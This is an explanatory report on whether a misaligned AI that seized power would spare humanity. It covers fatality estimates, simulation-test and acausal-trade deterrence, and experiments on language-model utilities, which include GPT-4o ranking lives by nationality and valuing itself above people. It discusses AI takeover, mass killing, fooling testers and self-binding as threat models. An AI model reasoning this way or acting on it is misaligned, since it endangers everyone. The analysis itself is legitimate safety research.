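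Human conservation has also been more generous than their examples suggest. Governments now protect roughly a sixth of the world's land, at least on paper, and much of that protection extends to unappealing species that happen to live there. An AI with a full Dyson swarm would give up a far smaller share of its resources by sparing Earth's sunlight. But much of the protected land was poorly suited to farming or building, and an AI might likewise prefer to protect the places it had least use for.

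Conservation aims to save species and ecosystems, and it often treats individual animals harshly. Park managers fence animals in, move them, cull them when there are too many and control their breeding. An AI that treated people this way could keep a few thousand of them in good health, take the rest of the planet, and still meet the usual test of success in conservation, the survival of the species.

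## The view that slight concern for humans would be enough

Paul Christiano doesn't dispute that an AI with no concern for people would have some reason to use the things they need to live, but he argues in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that this reason would be so weak that almost any preference about people could outweigh it. He guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans than by sparing them. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because distant galaxies pass out of reach while the AI waits. Christiano thinks keeping Earth liveable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

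To show how small these fractions are, he notes that a trillionth of what humanity earns in a year is about $100. A billionth would be about $100,000 (calculated here), less than the yearly budget of a large national park. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than a trillionth of their resources protecting the environment, and even respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

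The comparison has a weakness, because a society's spending on an obscure cause usually comes from a few people who care about it a great deal, and a single AI with one set of goals might have no equivalent of those people. Christiano, however, expects an advanced mind to have many loosely connected preferences, a few of which would probably concern people.

Christiano applies the same arithmetic to Soares's argument that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival. He answers that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans, and leave them with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it serious trouble.

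Slight hostility would matter too, because an AI that slightly disliked having people around would lose almost nothing by getting rid of them. Christiano therefore doesn't conclude that people would be safe. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 percent, and disagrees with people who put it near 99 percent.

### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care slightly about humans is that people care slightly about weaker creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. People kill cows for meat, but he thinks they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. This kindness evolved without anyone trying to produce it, so he finds it strange to be confident that training would leave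 an AI with a million times less of it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to accidents of our history. Our ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among allies and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. He expects that an AI, having a different history, would have none of this kindness. Christiano replies that if many separate causes each pushed humans towards kindness, kindness can't be very hard to produce, and other minds probably have their own causes for it.

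He does find one opposing argument compelling. Most of human evolution happened before people were clever enough to see when kindness put them at a disadvantage. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so if kindness were a serious handicap in training, it would eventually be trained away. Whether it is a handicap depends on what developers reward, which could change as they train systems for competition or long unsupervised work.

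Soares and Yudkowsky are more doubtful that AIs would acquire stray concerns in the first place. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to their book, they note that people come to care slightly about almost any idea they meet. They suspect this is a human quirk that an AI wouldn't share, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

### Other ways people could die

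Slight concern would protect people only where sparing them requires little sacrifice. Christiano thinks that if humanity died after a takeover, the most likely cause would be a war between AIs, where sparing people could require a large sacrifice. The AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one of them could lose the war because of it. Each side would then have to weigh people's survival against a large share of everything it hoped to own.

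An AI only just strong enough to take over could also be dangerous. It might threaten to kill large numbers of people to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. It might find no reliable way to disarm people except killing them. A very powerful AI would have easier ways to win, so Christiano thinks killing people would give it almost no advantage.

An AI might also want something that conflicts with human life. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and one that values the present so much more than the future that a month's delay seems like a large loss.

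### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on similar arguments in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. All his figures assume that a takeover has already happened. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, or if it copies their minds into a computer in a way they would still object to after reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover killing everyone within 300 years.

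He starts with the risk that industrial expansion makes Earth unliveable. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He sees about a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. He therefore estimates a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

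An AI that cares slightly about humans might still not spare them. It might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might be in an industrial race too competitive for any of them to slow down. Greenblatt also considers an AI that sincerely has this concern but never gets round to acting on it. He observes that human organizations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

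He also allows a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome these obstacles. Including this motive lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 percent, which raises the chance of protection to about 72 percent (calculated here). The possibility that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly raises the chance of protection a little more. Greenblatt's final estimate is a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain why he divides the 25 percent this way.

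The AI might also actively want to kill people or transform them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans feature so much in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because he expects an AI that reflected on its goals to settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. The takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill more people.

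| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, extinction included |
| Active wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, extinction included |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

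If the three extinction risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction (calculated here). Greenblatt puts it at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects roughly 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings his average death toll to about 50 percent of humanity. Half of that average comes from cases in which everyone dies, so it doesn't mean that a takeover would probably kill half of humanity.

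In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers disputed Greenblatt's figures for the takeover. One argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missile launches, sabotage and rival AIs, and that releasing an engineered virus once it had enough robots would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replies that coups among humans kill surprisingly few people, and that if an AI were gaining control gradually, killing people would only provoke resistance. Another reader answers that coup leaders want a population to rule. This seems a good objection, since an AI with its own robots wouldn't need human workers or taxpayers.

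### How much depends on the 85 percent

The estimate depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 percent figure. In his simpler calculation, each ten-percentage-point reduction in that figure adds about eight points to the chance that slight concern fails to protect people from industrial expansion (this report's calculation).

A reader of the Redwood Research post accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that an AI would have even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader allows about 1 percent for preferences that come from training, 1 percent for acausal trade with humans elsewhere who kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 percent for dealings with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from 68 percent to 12 (calculated here).

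This reader argues that it would be hard to make an AI care about people themselves in a way that lasted as the AI became far more intelligent, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Greenblatt thinks some small preference for respecting what existing beings want could arise by default, without serious effort beyond what is commercially useful. This disagreement is why their estimates differ so much, and nobody has a system on which to test who is right.

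Greenblatt later gave less hopeful figures. In the discussion he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade with others would give it the incentive at about 75 percent, provided that it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 percent (calculated here). But the conditions might not hold, and he agrees that the motives are correlated, so the true figure is lower. Asked by a commenter how much of his case rested on each, he guessed about 60 percent on trade, which is a separate argument with its own difficulties, and 40 percent on the AI's own concern. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than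 half of humanity to about 35 percent, and gave 25 percent for something effectively like extinction.

Another critic doubts there is much room between the extremes. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and so would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over. The argument is persuasive for AIs that humans could still hurt, but it applies less to Greenblatt's scenario, in which the AI already has effectively all power and resistance would be futile.

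### What slight concern would pay for

Keeping humans alive could mean several things, and Greenblatt ranks them by how much of the AI's resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take less. Uploads, digital copies of people's minds, would take the least, which he thinks might be about a trillionth.

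The differences come almost entirely from delay. Greenblatt says that a patient AI would lose far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources by giving humans a whole star after a few decades. If 4.1 billion galaxies are within reach and each has as many stars as the Milky Way, one star is about 10⁻²¹ of the total (calculated here). The AI would lose very little by giving up that much sunlight, and more by waiting.

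Greenblatt imagines the AI expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, pausing to move people into them, and then finishing the expansion. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving Earth undamaged and growing more in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. An AI willing to wait a month but not a year would therefore build the shelters and let the oceans boil.

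Uploading people saves the AI less time than the ranking suggests. The AI would still have to find and scan everyone before its industry killed them, and Greenblatt says this would delay it about as much as sheltering them would. If preserving Earth would delay the AI only a few months more than scanning, the gap between his figures for Earth and for uploads looks too wide.

Some commenters think the AI would still prefer to store copies of people. If it were saving people in case someone else later wanted to buy them, stored copies would suit more kinds of buyers, and it could rebuild a solar system for them on request. Greenblatt answers that an AI that cared about people would probably respect their objection to being copied, since doing so would take so few extra resources. He counts people as dead if their copies are never run, but expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies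 would do so because it would take very few resources.

Whether an outcome counts as survival therefore depends on the person. Someone who regarded a digital copy as a continuation of their life might welcome being copied, which would use the fewest resources and allow a far higher standard of living than a shelter could offer. One commenter expects many religious people to find being copied more frightening than death.

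### Relative and absolute concern

Greenblatt and Christiano assume that an AI with slight concern for humans would give up a tiny share of whatever it has. Greenblatt's critics object that an AI could prefer a saved Earth to an empty one and never act on that preference. Suppose the AI had to give up a billionth of the reachable galaxies to save Earth, which is about four galaxies with the fastest probes that Armstrong and Sandberg consider (calculated here). The AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer keeping the four galaxies to saving the people.

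One commenter compares slight concern for humans to a shopper's slight liking for apples. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples, unless they like variety for its own sake.

Let R be the AI's resources, f the fraction it would lose by sparing Earth, and v the value it places on a saved Earth. If every additional galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the last, it loses fR by sparing Earth and does so only if v is greater than fR. This is absolute concern, and the more resources the AI expects to have, the less likely it is to act on it. If the AI instead values resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same, it loses ln R − ln(R − fR), which for small f is almost exactly f. It then spares Earth if v is greater than f, regardless of the size of R. This is relative concern.

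An example from the reader who gave the 10 to 15 percent estimate shows how much this matters. In it, the AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. By killing eight billion people it would lose eight billion units, the value of eight million stars. Even at the low end of Christiano's range, sparing humanity would mean giving up a trillionth of the reachable stars, or about a billion stars on the same assumptions about galaxies as before (calculated here). An AI with these values would therefore kill everyone.

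Greenblatt replies that he means slight concern in the relative sense, or caring enough about humans to allocate them between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He accepts that if an AI's preference is only mild, the size of the available galaxies could outweigh it. He also agrees that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans, because it would see no reason to favour the beings who were using the matter first.

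He argues that relative concern is natural by pointing to people. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to obtain one more galaxy, and they wouldn't destroy a planet of aliens when they could leave it alone by giving up so little. These examples seem to involve a rule about how to treat others more than an amount of resources set aside for them. An AI with such a rule would spare people no matter how much it valued the galaxies.

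The objector thinks human reactions of this kind come from scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond in much the same way to large and small quantities, and expects a very advanced AI not to have it because it would damage the AI's reasoning elsewhere. This argument seems too strong, because a person can know how large a galaxy is, and plan competently with that knowledge, while still refusing to commit murder for one. But competent planning doesn't require the refusal either, so the argument doesn't settle whether training would produce an AI that refuses such trades.

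Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that, to spare people, the AI would have to enjoy having them around more than whatever it could build out of their bodies. Another commenter estimates how much computation the AI might give up by keeping them. If a kilogram of matter can perform 10³⁵ operations per second, and a comfortable life takes a hundred times a person's weight in matter, keeping one person alive for a second uses matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations. If the AI mainly wanted computation, few of its other preferences could outweigh that, unless it also cared about what the people wanted.

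Relative concern can also fail, because an AI might be willing to give a tiny share of its resources to each of a vast number of causes. If it had a billion other concerns as strong as its concern for people, and each took a billionth of its resources to satisfy, those alone would use up everything it had (calculated here). It would have to choose among its concerns, and it might not choose people.

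### Concern for an altered humanity

An AI might also care slightly about something other than people as they are. Soares and Yudkowsky suppose, for argument's sake, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among billions of other preferences. They expect the other preferences to distort this one, so that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to alter them. The phrase could also be interpreted in many ways. An AI could grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

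Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think that few of the many things that could count as caring would lead to a flourishing humanity. One of Greenblatt's commenters objects that if tiny motives are enough to decide Earth's fate, the AI could also act on a tiny motive to make Earth beautiful or save its ecosystem, which might involve removing the people.

Greenblatt answers that his 8 percent estimate for active motives already covers such cases. He adds that an AI could do something destructive with Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources. This second point better supports the claim that humans would survive than the claim that they would keep a reserve, since they would have lost the planet.

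A commenter points out that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would find it much harder to protect them all during an industrial expansion. Wild animals depend on ecosystems that shelters couldn't easily reproduce. Such an AI would have a better reason to preserve the whole Earth, but a weaker reason to do anything for humans if preserving it took too many resources.

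Christiano thinks more kinds of concern for humans would be enough than Soares does. He argues that most people trying to help a weaker species that could talk would try something else if the species hated the proposed help. He doesn't think a helper has to understand a creature's deepest interests to avoid doing something the creature considers as bad as murder. Soares replies that the creatures might agree to each of a series of changes and end up in a condition they would never have chosen at the start, much as a teenager might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy if given the power.

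Soares said the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources doesn't rule that out, because changing them might take few resources too.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can't test a superintelligent AI, but they can test how current systems value human lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. They repeated the questions with the order swapped, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

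From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Their method treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.25, for example, the model picks x about 92 percent of the time (calculated here). The largest models gave consistent answers. They preferred x to y, y to z and z to x less than 1 percent of the time.

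Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the model's answers. From these curves they calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people. If asked directly, it might deny ranking people by country.

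These ratios magnify small differences in utility. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a. With a equal to 1, a utility difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one (calculated here), so the ten-to-one figure is a less exact measure of prejudice than it looks.

The logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well, so the models valued going from 10 lives to 100 about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An AI that valued galaxies this way would have something close to relative rather than absolute concern, and could spare Earth at little loss to itself. But the curve describes answers about numbers of people, and extending it to billions of galaxies is a guess.

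The forced choice is the most obvious weakness of the design. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two scales. The answers again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but GPT-4o consistently chose the neutral point when a five-point scale included one. The preference for some countries could therefore be a product of a question that doesn't allow a tie. It could also be a real preference that GPT-4o hides when it can give a neutral answer, as its denials in *Utility Engineering* would suggest. The results from the two scales are consistent with both explanations.

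The preferences may also depend on the setting in which a model is used. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked countries differently when that setting changed. Its utility experiment applies the same test to 50 outcomes in six areas, including human lives in seven regions, money, animals and the model's own survival. If an AI's ranking of countries depends on its setting, a concern for human life measured in one setting may not carry over to the very different one that would follow a takeover.

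*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models act on what they say they value. Some of its fitted utilities are for lives, and saving 60 humans scored highly. Judges compared pairs of pieces of work without knowing which was attached to the outcome the model valued more. Across 8,400 pairs, the work attached to the preferred outcome was no better overall, and the judges called more than half the pairs a tie (calculated here). The gaps in utility were large, averaging 2.18, so a lack of real preference between the outcomes can't easily explain the result.

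A model that always does its best would also produce this result, since it would have no extra effort to give. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-rated outcome more than 60 percent of the time when they answered in their own words, but naming an outcome takes no effort. Sparing Earth would take deliberate work, such as building shelters or moving factories into space. An AI whose stated concern had no effect on its work might say that it wanted people to live but never do any of this.

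## The view that others would pay or pressure an AI to spare Earth

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody else gave it a reason to. It might suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers were watching how it treated humans. It might trade with agents in places it could never reach, or expect to meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for humans or object to their destruction. More than half of Greenblatt's case relies on such incentives.

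Even a weak incentive could be enough to make an AI spare humanity. Christiano points out in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Those who had kept control of their own AI would therefore have enough resources to reward other AIs for sparing humans. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, adds in the same discussion that even an indifferent AI would be unsure how other powerful beings might respond to its actions.

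### Testing an AI in a simulation

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people could start deterring a dangerous AI long before anyone built one. He imagined an AI in 2040 that wanted only to work out a calculation to 400 decimal places and was about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. Nelson would promise publicly in 2007 that if a friendly AI appeared instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly and found a harmless way to calculate.

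A real rogue AI that had read the internet would know about the promise and couldn't be sure whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson thought this had a small chance of working. In case he had worded the promise badly, he also promised to ask the friendly AI what promise would have worked best and then act as if he had made it.

Nelson chose an easy case, since the simulators could give his AI everything it wanted by letting it finish one calculation. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) tries to deter an AI that always wants more. He proposes that if people end up with a superintelligent AI that shares their goals, they should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could use real planets with fake stars overhead, and wait for life there to evolve and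 build AI.

To pass the test, an AI that takes over must prevent rival AIs from appearing and otherwise leave people unharmed. Then, before it becomes much more intelligent or starts checking whether its world is real, it must change its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

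An AI that wasn't in a simulation could change its code to bind itself not to harm people, then take the rest of the universe. As it expanded, it would grow more confident that its world was real, since few simulators would bother to build so much, but it would already be bound. Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI might find it hard to bind itself reliably, because it would have to solve much the same problem that its makers had failed to solve.

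He would reduce the prize in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if some free human population survived. He doesn't expect this to restrain an AI that would be more likely to win if it killed people, because a few planets are worth little compared with the chance to take everything.

### When sparing Earth pays

Suppose that using the whole reachable universe is worth 1 to an AI, and that every part of it is worth the same. Let c be the share it loses by leaving a reserve, p the chance it gives to being in a test, and r the prize for passing, measured on the same scale. If an AI that fails gets nothing, sparing Earth pays when

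p × r > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose that sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of the AI's resources. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI is being tested, and that the reward for passing is equal to a hundredth of its resources. The expected gain from sparing Earth is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, and the expected loss is almost exactly 10⁻⁹, so the AI expects to gain ten times what it loses. It would break even if the chance of a test fell to one in ten million, or if the reward fell to a thousandth.

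Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for sparing one gives the AI a reason to accept only if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent (calculated here). He says that ten is a made-up number and that the simulators should set the reward once they know how likely humanity was to succeed.

The table shows the smallest prize that would make it worthwhile for an AI to give up a billionth of its resources to leave a reserve. The last column gives the number of people who would have to hand over their whole share to provide one prize, if eight billion people had kept control of their AI and divided a universe of the same size equally. All figures were calculated for this report.

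| Chance the AI gives to a test | Smallest prize that works | People needed to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | a billionth | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | about a ten-millionth | about 800 |
| 1 in a million | a thousandth | 8 million |
| 1 in a billion | everything | 8 billion |

The result therefore depends mainly on p, which nobody knows how to measure. The tester also has to want people spared. If the AI saw a nine-in-ten-million chance of a tester who would give it the same reward for using Earth up, that would cancel nine-tenths of the expected gain, and the example would only break even (calculated here).

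Matolcsi thinks the tests would more likely favour people, because Earth's descendants have the most reason to simulate this point in its history. One commenter asked whether, by the same reasoning, humans should be kind to crows in case the descendants of crows won in some other history and are now simulating us. Matolcsi replied that some people alive now hope to run such simulations, while no crow has ever planned to.

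He also thinks that we are probably in a simulation ourselves, but that this shouldn't really affect what we do. That is awkward for a scheme that relies on an AI changing its behaviour because it thinks it is probably in one. He answers that the AI, unlike us, would have a good guess about what its simulators wanted, although that guess would come largely from essays like his.

### Trading with agents it never meets

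Matolcsi regards his scheme as a form of acausal trade, and some versions of the trade need no simulation. Much of this debate assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which chance events among atoms split the world into branches. All the branches are real, but some have more weight than others. Suppose humans keep control in one branch and an AI takes over in another. The humans would be willing to give up ten spare planets in their branch if the AI spared Earth in its own, and the AI would be willing to spare one planet to have those ten used as it likes. The bargain works only if each can predict the other well enough.

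Christiano mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents far away are choosing, so it may do better by acting in ways they would all like. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares replies that the idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he has examined it closely.

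Soares had set out his wider objection in 2022 in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which opens with a tweet suggesting that an AI devoted to making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. The suggestion relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other agents' predictions of it. Soares says people mistakenly conclude that such agents are friendly to one another. Such an AI would still leave people a star only if doing so got it more of what it wanted, and someone would have to give it something in return.

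The number of simulations therefore shouldn't matter to an AI concerned with reality as a whole, as Soares argues in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. If people spread the same budget over a thousand times as many tests, each prize becomes a thousand times smaller, and the offer is worth no more. Soares accepts that if humans survive in 1/X of worlds and spend 1/Y of their resources on the AI's goals, the offer is worth making when 1/(XY) is more than the share of resources the AI gives up by leaving the reserve. If X is a million and Y is a hundred, 1/(XY) is one hundred-millionth, as in the worked example.

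An AI might instead care about its copies' experiences in proportion to how many copies have them, in which case a great many simulated tests could sway it. Soares says that such an AI should treat the tests as a threat and ignore them, since people would run them only if they expected it to give in. Matolcsi replies that he isn't threatening anyone, since even an AI that refuses gets a comfortable retirement. He would still run the tests, because the first AI to take over may not reason as Soares expects, and because they would probably use few resources compared with the prizes.

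Other readers noted that trade only moves resources from branches where humans keep control to branches where they lose it, so it can't help if humans lose control in every branch. Anything that made a takeover less likely in general would also make this kind of reserve more likely.

### Who would pay, and why for us

Soares thinks that very few of the branches near ours may contain people able to pay. He points out that a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20 percent of branches. Someone unsure whether a bridge will hold may put the odds at 50 percent, though it would hold in nearly every branch or in hardly any. If humanity's failure were similarly settled, success might take 75 lucky quantum events in a row, each with even odds. Those branches would have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Even if the survivors spent everything they had, and could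 reach as many stars as the most optimistic estimate allows, their offer would be worth about a thirty-seventh of one star (calculated here).

If the prize is a hundredth, setting aside a billionth as a reserve stops being worthwhile after 23 such events (calculated here). The trade therefore still makes sense after a good deal of bad luck, but only for far fewer than 75 events.

Matolcsi answers that the people who pay could belong to any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same scheme, even one that split from ours 200 years ago. Greenblatt uses Soares's own career as a check. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, and his birth depended on a chance event at conception, then one quantum event can change humanity's odds by one in ten billion, which is far more than one in 4 × 10²².

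This is a good argument against the 75 events if one goes back several decades, and Soares agrees that 75 are very likely enough over 50 years. It doesn't make the trade work by itself, because one in ten billion is still ten times too small to pay for a reserve that costs a billionth (calculated here). Soares adds that if one goes back further, the survivors would be strangers to us, with a great many other doomed populations to consider.

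In his 2022 essay he also asks why anyone would pay for humans in particular, when simulators could spend their resources on so many other things. A related worry is that the payers wouldn't know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks, and survivors couldn't easily work out which had killed their counterparts elsewhere. Matolcsi has a convincing answer, which is that the survivors can pick at random from the AIs that a civilization like theirs might have built. If a hundred kinds were equally likely, a paperclip AI would get its ten planets in only 1% of the branches where humans succeed. But it would also have to give up Earth in only 1% of the branches where they fail, so the exchange is still ten planets for one.

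Survivors might also prefer to keep the planets for themselves. Matolcsi thinks a small minority could compensate the AI, and estimates that 80 people would be enough if the AI had to wait a year and lost a hundred-millionth of its resources. He wants to commit now because he fears that after a million safe years he would no longer see the point. A commenter compares this to a child who orders his adult self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune that way. He eventually promised to support the scheme only if nobody had found a serious new objection, which is fairly weak evidence for an AI to act on.

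The survivors could also help by recreating Earth in a universe that humans controlled. One reader preferred this because it seemed easier than persuading an AI elsewhere to spare the original. Someone who considers a recreated person the same person has little reason to pay an AI to spare Earth.

Greenblatt suggests that other evolved species might also pay, as a kind of mutual insurance. He imagines three planets, each with a 50 percent chance of losing to its own AI, whose inhabitants agree that any who survive will pay to save the rest. If the AIs accept payment, everyone on a given planet dies only if all three planets lose, which lowers the chance from 50 percent to 12.5 percent (calculated here).

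Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour in his throat who asks healthy people to share an insurance policy. He argues that civilizations that could see their own odds were good would refuse. Greenblatt replies that people should buy the policy before anyone knows who will fall ill, and that we don't yet know whether our own civilization is a competent one. Soares thinks that civilizations like ours might still all fail for the same reason, leaving nobody to pay an AI to spare us.

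Greenblatt also makes a rough estimate that doesn't depend on a contract. If evolved life controls 1 percent of all resources and uses a millionth of that to save others, it can offer a hundred-millionth of the total, ten times what the reserve in the worked example requires. Soares is willing to assume the 1 percent but doubts that a millionth of it would go to saving others, because he expects most species to help those closest to themselves. Both came to think that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people.

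### Whether an AI could tell a test from reality

The simulators would have to invent histories, and Soares argued at first that an AI could detect this. He compared the problem to a gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out. Anyone can draw a plausible arrangement of the spread-out gas, but almost none of those arrangements would lead back to the corner if time ran in reverse. Similarly, simulators might invent civilizations that look plausible but that physics almost never produces, so an AI could be nearly certain that its own world was real.

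Matolcsi replied that the AI wouldn't know any better than the simulators which histories physics produces. He and Soares argued about this at length and began drafting a bet for judges to settle, but Soares conceded before they had finished drafting it. He accepted that simulators needn't invent anyone, because they could watch real aliens evolve and wait until one species was about to release a dangerous AI. He also accepted that AIs would do better on the whole by taking the offers if they couldn't tell the simulations from reality. Another commenter still thought Soares's original argument was right.

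Soares hasn't conceded that a superintelligence would be easy to fool. Matolcsi's rules partly avoid this difficulty by having the AI commit early on. He also suggests that simulators could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning, though he isn't sure that would be ethical. *Message to Any Future AI*, which builds on Nelson's idea, suggests that a simulation testing the AI's kindness might be nested inside others, with no way to know how many, so an AI that saw through one test would still have to worry about another.

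Greenblatt points out that the AI would have to give up the most to protect people during and just after the takeover, when it might still be poor at predicting distant agents. If those agents knew that they couldn't influence its early choices, they would have no reason to reward them. A firm human commitment made in advance might solve this, so it matters that Matolcsi's promise is so loose.

The AI might also not take the argument seriously. Matolcsi notes that some politically shrewd people would never give up anything real because of a simulation they had never seen, and an AI could be like them.

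### Selling people to aliens

Soares had already accepted that an AI might sell stored copies of human minds to aliens. After conceding to Matolcsi, he argued that the simulation scheme is much the same as such a sale. Instead of hiding and paying an AI two stars to spare its makers, aliens could buy the makers for one star and give them the other. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to preserve its makers, or copies of their minds, to sell.

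The prospect of a sale to aliens is a better reason to expect an AI to store copies of humans than to keep Earth habitable, unless the AI expects many buyers who want a population that has never died out. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have reached Earth. Even if the AI and the aliens both expanded at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years (calculated here, ignoring the expansion of space). Over that time, stored copies would be far easier to keep than a habitable planet.

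How people fared would also depend on why the buyers wanted them. Soares hopes that humans who could buy doomed aliens would do so out of compassion and give them a good life, and he expects that some aliens would do the same for us. Others would want people for their own purposes. Since his exchange with Matolcsi, he has acknowledged that the share of aliens bound by something like a contract is "not vanishingly small", but he still advises people to expect oblivion after a takeover or, if not that, something very strange.

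### Open deals with misaligned AIs

In 2025 some AI safety researchers proposed a more ordinary bargain, to be made while people were still in control. A developer would openly offer a possibly misaligned AI something it wanted in return for admitting its goals or doing honest work. Both sides would exist in the same world and could talk, and the developer could see whether the AI had delivered. The bargain would aim to prevent a takeover, whereas Nelson and Matolcsi are trying to influence an AI that has already taken over.

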